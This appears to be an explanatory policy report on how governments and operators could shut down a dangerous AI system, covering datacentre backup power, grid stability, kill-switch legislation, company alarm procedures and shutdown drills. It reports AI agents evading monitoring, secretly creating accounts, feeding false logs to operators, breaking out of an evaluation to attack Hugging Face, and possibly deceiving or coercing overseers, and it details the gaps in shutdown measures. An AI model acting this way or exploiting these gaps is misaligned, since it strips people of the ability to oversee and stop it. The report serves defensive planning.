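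Shalin Savalia, who works on datacentre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that during such an event the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". A government that opened a substation breaker to stop a dangerous AI system could well find that the system kept running. The events are weaker evidence about training campuses, since much of the computing in Northern Virginia is for customers who expect no interruptions and pay for plenty of backup.

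American officials now treat datacentres' backup generators as a reserve for the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast datacentres to run on their generators so that residents could use air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Luke and Harrison describe a winter storm that January, when the energy secretary authorised three grid companies to give instructions to datacentres. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that the utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to take Amazon's Mississippi datacentres off the grid at peak times. It is therefore becoming normal for officials to ask datacentres to leave the grid, but they assume the datacentres will keep computing.

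### Why a mass disconnection endangers the grid

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use, second by second. If many datacentres disconnect at once, the surplus energy speeds up the generators. The American grid's alternating current normally completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz), and this frequency rises as the generators speed up. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

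If either goes too far, protective equipment disconnects more customers or power stations to save them from damage, which disturbs the grid further. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) explains how a routine fault can grow into a wider blackout this way. The second group of departures in Virginia in 2026 was a mild example.

The heavy spinning parts of generators slow the change down, because it takes energy to speed them up. Engineers call this resistance inertia and measure it by the kinetic energy stored in the machines. The frequency initially changes at this rate:

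*initial rate of change = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E)*

Here *f₀* is the normal frequency, *ΔP* is the demand lost and *E* is the stored kinetic energy. The factor of 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 2% increase in energy raises the speed by only about 1%.

If 3 gigawatts of datacentres disconnect from a 60 Hz grid that stores 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, the frequency starts to rise at 60 × 3 / (2 × 200), or 0.45 Hz per second.

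Texas is a good real example because it has many datacentres and its grid is largely separate from the rest of the country's. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT, 2026), studied one case with about 201 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and another with about 174. The grid can lose at most 3,200 megawatts of demand at once without risking instability, according to *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026). With 174 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a loss of that size would make the grid's frequency rise at 0.55 Hz per second.

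The limit is meant to keep the frequency below 60.4 Hz, according to GridMonitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025). If the frequency rose by 0.55 Hz per second and power stations did not respond, it would reach 60.4 Hz in about 0.7 seconds. Inertia is sometimes lower still. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018, since updated) gives a 2024 minimum of 130 gigawatt-seconds, at which the frequency would reach 60.4 Hz in about half a second.

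The formula gives only the initial rate. The peak frequency also depends on how quickly power stations can reduce their output. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) says its first study of the limit used conditions from 2:47 am on 12 March 2024, when power stations had unusually little room to reduce output. Inertia was only moderate at the time. It tends to be lowest when there is plenty of wind and sun, but wind and solar farms can reduce their output. The worst time for a mass disconnection may therefore be a quiet night when most power stations are already running near their minimum. The study assumed that the lost demand stayed off, as it would in a shutdown.

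A sudden loss of demand raises the frequency more on a small grid than on a large one. In December 2022, a fault in West Texas removed about 1,560 megawatts of demand, much of it from oil and gas sites. ERCOT (2025) found that the frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took 12 minutes and 27 seconds to recover. The Virginia event of July 2024 was about the same size, but the frequency reached only 60.047 Hz and recovered in about four minutes, because Virginia belongs to a much larger grid that covers most of eastern North America. If Texas had lost the 3,800 megawatts of demand that PJM lost in 2026, it would have exceeded its limit.

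A utility could probably disconnect any one of today's datacentres safely. New Carlisle, the largest, would use up about a third of the Texas limit if it were there. The danger comes from disconnecting several at once, which a government would have to do to enforce an agreement. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of large customers, mostly datacentres, that could each cut demand by more than 3,200 megawatts after a fault if they used all the power they are permitted. None of the four uses that much yet.

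### Disconnecting in stages

Operators can avoid most of the danger by disconnecting datacentres in stages and letting the frequency recover after each one. For example, suppose a government wants to take 15 gigawatts of datacentres off the Texas grid, which is about as much demand as ERCOT's study assumed from large electronic customers, such as datacentres and cryptocurrency miners. Suppose also that the grid stores 174 gigawatt-seconds and takes 12.5 minutes to recover after each stage, as it did in December 2022.

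| Size of each stage | Initial rise in frequency | Number of stages | Time from first cut to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GW (everything at once) | 2.6 Hz per second | 1 | None |
| 3 GW | 0.52 Hz per second | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 2 GW | 0.34 Hz per second | 8 | About an hour and a half |
| 1 GW | 0.17 Hz per second | 15 | About three hours |

Cutting everything at once would exceed the limit almost fivefold. Stages of 3 gigawatts would stay below it, but with hardly any room for error. Stages of 1 gigawatt seem more sensible, and they match a rule Texas already applies to new projects, that a single grid fault must not cut off more than 1 gigawatt of customer demand.

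The shutdown may take even longer than three hours. Fifteen gigawatts is about 40% of the demand on the Texas grid when its inertia was lowest in 2024, so many power stations would have to shut down as the datacentres disconnected. The grid would lose inertia with each power station, so the later stages would change the frequency faster than the early ones. A few hours' warning would help, because the operators could plan which power stations to turn off.

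A cooperative owner could make cutting the power much easier by stopping its computing jobs gradually, so that the utility opens the breaker on a nearly idle site. If every site reduced its demand evenly over an hour, demand on the Texas grid would fall by 250 megawatts a minute, and power stations could lower their output to match. The grid operator should plan for sudden cuts anyway, because an owner who has broken an agreement may refuse to help.

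Three hours matters little for enforcement if the breakout time is several weeks, but it could be far too long for an emergency stop, since an AI system in the last datacentre on the list would have that long to copy itself elsewhere. The authorities could disconnect the most dangerous site first and simultaneously cut the network links to the others. They would have to warn the grid operator about cutting the links too, because chips that serve customers use less electricity when no requests arrive. The eastern, western and Texas grids are largely separate, so operators could work through the stages on all three at once.

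Disconnecting datacentres in stages protects the grid, but it doesn't stop their backup generators from starting. If the generators start as designed, the grid loses 15 gigawatts of demand while the chips keep running. Planners should therefore arrange for each site's generators to be disabled before anyone opens its breaker.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas already requires some datacentres to let their power be cut off. *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, is meant to prevent blackouts, not to stop AI, but a law for shutting down AI would need much of the same equipment and chain of command.

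The law's main duty applies during "firm load shed", when utilities cut off customers as a last resort because there is not enough electricity for everyone. Each utility must have a protocol for curtailing its large customers at such times, and must install any equipment needed to do so before connecting them. The duty covers customers that connected after 31 December 2025 and take electricity directly from the high-voltage network. It exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. The utility should consult the customer "to the extent feasible", but does not need its agreement.

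A separate provision on backup power covers sites that request a new or larger connection and would draw more than 75 megawatts in total, a threshold that the state's utility commission can lower. The owner must tell the utility about any backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand. In an energy emergency, once the grid operator, ERCOT, has used nearly all the other reserves it can buy, it may direct the utility to make the customer either start those generators or reduce its demand. ERCOT doesn't need a court or a politician to approve each order.

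The law also creates a voluntary programme in which large customers compete to sell reductions in demand. They get at least 24 hours' notice before a reduction. When the governor signed the bill, Utility Dive reported that customers could take part by switching to backup generators.

Backup power makes the law much less useful for stopping AI. An owner with enough generators can obey the order, which relieves a grid that is short of electricity, and still keep every chip running. The law does not suspend pollution limits, so the owner might eventually have to turn the generators off, but that is a weak basis for a shutdown plan.

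The most useful part of the law for a government that wants to be able to switch off datacentres is probably the requirement that the equipment be installed before the site connects, when the owner's need for electricity is a strong reason to cooperate. A shutdown law could copy this requirement and add a remotely controlled breaker between the backup supplies and the chips. It would also need to cover older datacentres and off-grid power plants, and to allow shutdown orders when there is no shortage of electricity. Colgan and colleagues doubt that American authorities could lawfully give such an order quickly today.

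### Restarting

Restarting a datacentre takes more care than stopping it. After an emergency stop, investigators first have to find out what went wrong and whether the dangerous system is still on the site's disks. If engineers turn everything back on, they may restart that system too. They could begin with the network links disconnected, copy the records for the investigators, and reload only software they have checked.

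To restart the datacentre, engineers have to inspect the electrical equipment, recharge the batteries and get the cooling running before the chips start to produce heat. They then test the storage, the internal network and the chips, replace whatever has failed, and load the last saved state of any training run.

The grid operator must be ready too, because reconnecting datacentres disturbs the grid as much as disconnecting them. If 3 gigawatts of datacentres reconnected at once in the earlier example, the grid's frequency would start to fall at 0.45 Hz per second. Without any response from the power stations, it would reach 59.3 Hz in about 1.6 seconds, the point at which the Texas grid automatically begins to cut off other customers. NERC therefore wants grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. Battery systems tend to reconnect by themselves once the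 voltage recovers, while somebody usually has to switch a rotary UPS back by hand. A shutdown plan should include turning off automatic reconnection, or some sites might reconnect before anybody has decided that they should.

The datacentres that left the grid in July 2024 took hours to return, even though they had kept their power. A site would take longer to recover from a complete shutdown, perhaps a day after an orderly stop and several days after a sudden one, though these are rough guesses. The investigation could easily take longer than the technical work of restarting. OpenAI's pause in 2026 lasted two weeks without any loss of power.

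A power cut leaves the datacentre intact, apart from a few parts that may fail. The chips stay in their racks and the model weights stay on the disks, so the owner can restart by closing a breaker or getting diesel delivered. The shutdown therefore lasts only while somebody prevents the owner from restoring power. This is a serious weakness when the shutdown is meant to enforce an agreement that a government has broken, because the utility and the police who guard the substation answer to that government.

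The other side could prolong the shutdown by insisting that the site remove its large transformers, which are built to order and can take years to replace. A chip operating licence would also prolong it, with less physical work, since chips built to Petrie's design need new signatures whenever they restart.

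## Giving the order

A circuit breaker or a chip lock is useful only if somebody has the authority to use it in time. In the United States, the company that runs an AI system can stop it whenever it likes, but officials have much less power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that, under current law, neither federal nor state officials could cut off electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough. Their white paper, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, does not propose a remedy.

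### From monitoring to the grid

The white paper arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six steps. Cutting the power is the last step because it is the least precise and most costly response.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
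| 2. Disconnect it from the network and revoke its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The datacentre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compel others to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the owner of the building | Officials must reach many companies without missing one, using legal powers that are unsuitable, untested or both |
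| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first two rungs already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues see signs that AI agents can evade monitoring in tests. They also report that agents have acquired and used accounts their operators did not know about.

Officials might reach the last rung for any of four reasons. The developer might be unwilling to act because of the commercial or legal consequences, or it might be unable to. The AI system might have turned the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it. Or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. If these problems were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring in an emergency, all four would occur together in only one emergency in 10,000. But a capable AI system could cause all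 four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge, and Colgan and colleagues point out that a hostile one would try to.

### A rogue agent in rented space

Colgan and colleagues think a legal power to cut electricity would matter most in a moderately serious emergency, because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model from a leading AI developer and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation datacentre, a building where many companies rent space for their computing.

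The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on, so the developer cannot shut the agent down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more accounts for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of accounts to revoke. It starts taking payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. It also gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

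The datacentre's operator could probably switch off the rented machines within minutes, if it were willing. But it would be cutting off a paying customer whose records looked normal, and the customer might sue if the officials turned out to be wrong. Cutting power to the whole building would also stop every other tenant's work.

### How long the law would take

If private companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side when waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. A judge could sign one within hours, but the government's lawyers would first need a legal claim, some evidence and the name of the right company. As a rough guess, this preparation might take a day or two if the papers were drafted in advance,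 or a week or more if they weren't.

Finding the right company could take longer than persuading the judge, and difficulty in locating the AI agent is one of the white paper's five failure modes. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible, it did not know which model the system used. OpenAI identified the models as its own the following week. Until then, a government would not have known which company to order to shut them down.

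Backup power can make a shutdown plan fail, and so can legal and institutional uncertainty. Existing emergency powers over electricity and communications were written for other problems. The energy secretary's emergency instructions in the January storm, for instance, dealt with a strained grid. It is much less clear that an official could use such a power to cut off one customer because of what its computers were doing. A utility that doubted an order's legality might reasonably consult its lawyers before cutting the power.

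The government can move much faster when the company cooperates, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it had 90 minutes to comply. Officials knew which company to call, and the company still controlled its models. The case is therefore consistent with Colgan and colleagues, whose conclusion applies when either of those conditions fails.

The white paper is also limited to American domestic authority over the places where leading US models are served, and leaves out international coordination. It assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug would probably not work against them. A faster legal procedure would therefore help only against slower agents.

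### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering whether to give officials a more direct power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill is still in committee.

It would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and built it with computing power worth more than $100 million. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, if one of the following had happened outside testing:

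- the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it unintentionally killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- its developer or operator lost control of it, in the sense that it pursued a goal they had not intended.

The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable" and confirm that it had done so, and officials would then check. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

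This would be a large improvement for a dangerous system that a big AI company runs itself, but it would do little about the rogue agent in rented space. The firm running that agent would probably earn too little to be covered by the bill. The developer would be covered but couldn't stop the agent. The bill gives the Secretary no explicit power over the datacentre's operator or the utility. The Secretary could change the definition of a covered company by regulation, which could close part of the gap. More generally, Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

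The bill might not even cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models were being evaluated at the time, and the one mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers companies that make their technology available to others. A court might well decide that the exclusion no longer applies once an agent has broken out of its test, but a company that wanted to delay would have grounds to argue that the bill didn't apply.

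The fines may also be too small. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every day, so a larger one could afford to keep its system running for some time. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would return it to the route Colgan and colleagues describe.

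A Senate bill and another House bill, from Representative Kean, would also require kill switches, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar go further. They want to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, which would require shutdowns even if no incident had occurred. In a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), half of American adults wanted development paused.

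### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have barred developers from starting to train a large model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents with rogue agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to look again at requiring a shutdown capability (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

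The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

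The state cannot use the recommended powers until the legislature enacts them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the prospects for passage look fairly good.

The panel also wants companies to report serious incidents within 48 hours. California now allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, under the provision reproduced by Counsel Stack. The federal bill would allow 15 days. An official who hears about an escaped system two weeks later can investigate it, but is probably too late to order an emergency stop. Even 48 hours is much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its own staff to dismiss an alarm.

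### Blocking training before it starts

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government a different power, to block AI training that is too risky. Leading AI companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

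Blocking a training run is easier than stopping one, because nobody has to find an escaped agent or cut off electricity, and there is time for a hearing before the decision takes effect. The company also has to persuade the government to allow the run, whereas in an emergency the government may need a judge's approval to act. However, blocking new runs does not address models that already exist, and it depends on evaluators recognising a dangerous run in advance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's use of regulation to protect itself from competition. The concern is fair because Anthropic, which proposed the plan, is a leading company, although the plan would restrict Anthropic too.

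### Britain's last-resort powers

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was already debating. His new clause would allow regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of datacentres, or of AI systems that datacentres use or deploy. The text, published as *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, limits these powers to "an AI security or operational emergency". According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, the aim was to let the government intervene when an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. TechRound reported that eleven MPs and ControlAI backed the clause.

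Unlike the American bill, the clause covers the datacentre itself. A minister with this power could have ordered the colocation site to switch off the rogue agent's machines, regardless of who had built the model or how little the firm earned. But the clause left many details to later regulations, so Parliament would have had to approve the power before knowing exactly how it would work.

The House of Commons sent the bill to the House of Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers there and called them a "vital safety net", as ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

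The government rejected the calls in September, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline gives the main objection, that the most dangerous systems will come from the United States whatever Britain does. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch at all, since a foreign model may well run in a British datacentre. The refusal is the government's last reported position. The Lords considered the bill in a Grand Committee, which cannot adopt an amendment if anyone present objects, so supporters would have to win a vote at a later stage or change ministers' minds.

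### What the companies have promised

For now, an emergency stop depends mostly on the companies' own procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise was voluntary and concerned future decisions, although some newspapers called it a kill switch. Each company wrote its own procedure, and the promise did not require any particular equipment for stopping a model already running.

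OpenAI introduced its 30-minute limit for dismissing alarms after the Hugging Face incident. The alarms come from an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning. Scribner reports that the company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but alarms are easier to design for a known attack than for a new one.

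Anthropic has focused on whether AI monitors can detect sabotage at all. In its reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, it ran its monitoring 10 times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks in all 10 runs and missed 20 in all 10. Newer monitors may do better, but an automatic shutdown switch connected to that one would not have triggered during many of the attacks.

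### Operator or government?

The operator is the natural choice to hold the switch in an emergency, but it loses money whenever it stops a system. Legal liability gives it a reason to stop one anyway. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The lawsuit may persuade other companies that shutting down late can be expensive too.

If the government has to step in, it needs authority over the datacentre as well as the developer. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that before using this authority, officials should be able to answer four questions: where the incident comes from, what is the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A government could settle much of this in advance by keeping a list of large datacentres, with a phone number for each that someone answers day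 and night.

Court approval protects companies from a bad order, but it can take longer than the emergency. An executive order is faster and easier to abuse. A law could combine the two by letting an official suspend a system immediately, with the order lapsing after perhaps 72 hours unless a judge extends it. A mistaken order would then end after three days. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act take effect before any review, but they have no expiry date.

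### Should the switch be automatic?

Automatic shutdowns are routine in other industries. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers know what pressure is dangerous in a tank, but they have no comparably reliable way to measure whether an AI system is about to escape, and the system might try to deceive its monitors.

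False alarms would also be a problem. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will have 10 false alarms a day. The company would soon disconnect the monitor if each alarm shut down a datacentre, but few customers would notice if each alarm stopped only the session that caused it. Some commercial products can already stop individual sessions. Scribner describes one from the software company Salesforce that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a customer's entire account.

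Automatic triggers therefore seem sensible for small, reversible stops, with a person deciding on larger ones. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a useful compromise for the cases in between, because the stop goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to cancel it. Under this rule, an AI system gains nothing by confusing people or making them argue, though it could still try to convince them that the alarm was false.

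Rosenfeld (2026), in *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, goes much further, proposing mechanical breakers, not connected to the internet, that would cut power to the internet and so to AI. One attraction is that neither a government nor a company would control them. Such a breaker would be hard for an AI system to hack, but a false alarm could take hospitals and banks offline, and nobody would have the authority to overrule it.

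### How a government could abuse the power

A government that can shut down AI companies can also use that power to punish one that criticises it, or to help a competitor with better political connections. It could switch off a popular chatbot just before an election. It might not need to issue an order, because an official could get what the government wanted by mentioning the power in a private conversation, leaving nothing for a court to review.

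The definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act would make it fairly easy to find a pretext for a shutdown order. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". AI models quite often fail to follow instructions, and an official could describe many ordinary faults in those terms. Yet the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred, which might be too late in a real emergency. A better definition would specify the harm more narrowly but allow an order when severe harm was imminent.

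The bill contains several safeguards. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must report it to Congress and explain the decision. The company must preserve the model so that a wrongful shutdown can be undone. But the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, who can reject the appeal by doing nothing. The bill also sets no deadline for the court, so a company could lose its customers before it wins its case.

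The June order to Anthropic was aimed only at foreign nationals, but every customer lost access to two models. Whether or not the order was justified, an expiry date would have made the government defend it sooner. Legislators could also require officials to publish each order, and each informal request to shut something down, within a few days. For larger shutdowns, they could require the agreement of a second official whom the president cannot easily dismiss. That would add some delay, so the second official would have to be as easy to reach at night as the first.

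## Running a shutdown drill

Officials and engineers who have never practised a shutdown will probably discover the faults in their plan during an emergency. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* therefore proposes regular fire drills, in which companies would shut down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and face penalties if they refused. In the emergencies ControlAI has in mind, a regulator might need to stop several companies at once, or a developer might notice a serious problem in another company's system and lose hours or days trying to reach somebody who could switch it off.

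The model for a shutdown drill is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, set up in 1963 so that the two countries' leaders could communicate quickly in a nuclear crisis. Its operators still send a test message every hour, which gives them 8,760 results a year. ControlAI's drill would produce two a year, and unlike a test message, a shutdown interrupts everyone who uses the service.

The drill is only a proposal. In 2025 and 2026, governments and research institutes reported only tabletop exercises, in which nobody switched off a datacentre.

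### Exercises so far, and one real shutdown

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The players, who included current and former officials, acted as the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

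In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down infected systems but thought the government had poor means of doing so. They did not know which systems to switch off or how much harm a shutdown would cause. Their response also depended on whom they blamed, because they would have prepared for war if China had attacked but needed China's help quickly if an AI agent had escaped. They thought isolating suspect datacentres made sense whoever was responsible, so it is worth rehearsing.

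The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a similar simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. The players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Responding to the Unknown*, 2025). The institute ran two such exercises, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) concludes that they exposed a gap in people's understanding of the consequences.

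Other government exercises dealt with different problems. In April 2026, 14 executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services spent half a day at the Pentagon discussing how to defend military networks against an enemy's AI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Two exercises in the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covered how the agency and companies should share information. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds a similar gap in research, which deals almost entirely with preventing a loss of control and contains little on managing one.

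The closest thing to an unannounced drill was the American government's order to Anthropic in June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the timeline. Amazon reported its concerns to officials on a Thursday night. The next morning, officials spent hours unsuccessfully asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. They then phoned to set the 90-minute deadline, but users did not lose access until about 10 pm.

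The shutdown took about nine hours from the telephone call, six times the deadline, and more than four and a half hours from the written order. Much of the delay probably came from argument rather than engineering, because Anthropic disputed the danger. A drill with a willing company would have had no such dispute and been much faster. Restoring public access took 18 days.

### A programme of drills

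It makes sense to begin with exercises that cost almost nothing, and to move on to expensive ones only when the participants have passed. An independent timekeeper should record up to five times:

- **Detection:** a person or a monitoring system raises the alarm.
- **Decision:** somebody with authority gives the order.
- **Execution:** the last chip stops.
- **Confirmation:** somebody other than the operator has checked that it stopped.
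- **Restart:** normal work resumes.

OpenAI's procedures offer a benchmark for detecting problems and deciding what to do. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at the same time. The company also sets two 30-minute limits, which together mean it should decide within an hour.

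No standard exists for the later times, so the pass marks below are illustrative. A hall is a section of a datacentre with its own power and cooling.

| Drill | Participants | Times to record | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 10 to 16 people from the developer, datacentre operator, utility, grid operator and government | Detection and decision, in game time | The group decides within 60 minutes, and knows who gives the order, who carries it out and how to reach them |
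| Communications test | Whoever is on duty at the same organisations, day or night | Decision, and confirmation that each office received it | Every office answers within 10 minutes on a backup channel and rejects a forged order |
| Stop of one hall | The operator and developer, with an outside observer | All five | The racks lose power within 10 minutes of the order, and neighbouring halls keep running |
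| Stop of one site | The same people, plus the utility, grid operator, officials and main customers | All five | Every hall stops within 60 minutes of the order, no backup supply restarts the racks, and essential users still have a service |
| Coordinated stop | Several developers and operators, their grid operators and the government | All five at each site | Every site stops before the deadline, and the grid stays within its limits |

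A tabletop exercise could use the 0-to-5 warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that an AI system is hiding its intentions. At level 5, people's means of control are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. If players wait for level 5 to order a shutdown, the switch may already be useless, so they should learn to decide by level 4. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, want governments to define such triggers in advance and to give national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to test whether officials can apply a trigger to confusing evidence.

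A communications test should assume that ordinary telephones and email have failed. Players in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that a rogue agent would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network. The organisers should also send a forged order, because a datacentre whose staff obey any convincing caller is easy to sabotage. These tests don't interrupt anyone's work, so participants could run them weekly.

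Stopping one hall is the first drill that affects real chips. Datacentre staff already practise for power cuts by disconnecting the grid supply and checking that computing continues on batteries and generators. In a shutdown drill they pass only if the computing stops, which may be surprisingly hard for people trained only to keep the chips running.

The same batteries commonly last for several minutes, so in a five-minute drill a utility could open the substation breaker and close it again without stopping a single chip. The drill has to cut the power between the batteries and the racks, and the observer should measure chip activity rather than the position of the breaker.

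Staff should eventually practise with several faults at once. Amazon's customers in the Gulf lost two availability zones at once, so drills that disabled one zone at a time would have falsely reassured them. A shutdown drill might combine a failed software command with a site manager who is on leave.

A site drill also needs people from outside the AI industry. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government, brought together about 200 people from 70 organisations, including electricity, pipeline, communications and rail companies, to rehearse a long cyber conflict. The exercise highlighted how much these industries depend on each other, according to SANS's *SEC536*. A datacentre's customers and fuel suppliers may therefore notice shutdown problems that its own staff would miss.

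Grid operators have to agree the order and pace of any large shutdown, since a sudden one can endanger the grid. Software that reduces a datacentre's power gradually would help. The Executive Brief's *AI told a London data center to throttle* describes a test in which Emerald AI recreated British electricity demand during a Euro 2020 football match to see how its software would have responded. The software is designed to keep the most important jobs running, so a shutdown drill could use it to lower the power but would have to stop those jobs by other means.

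### One site, minute by minute

In this invented example, a 500-megawatt site has five halls used to train and serve models. The staff know a drill will happen this month, but not when.

| Minute | What happens | Time recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The organisers feed a simulated alarm into the developer's monitoring system | |
| 12 | The system pages the staff on call | Detection: 12 minutes |
| 40 | The staff cannot rule out a real danger, and the duty officer orders a stop | Decision: 28 minutes after the page |
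| 43 | The site manager calls back on a separate line to check that the order is genuine | |
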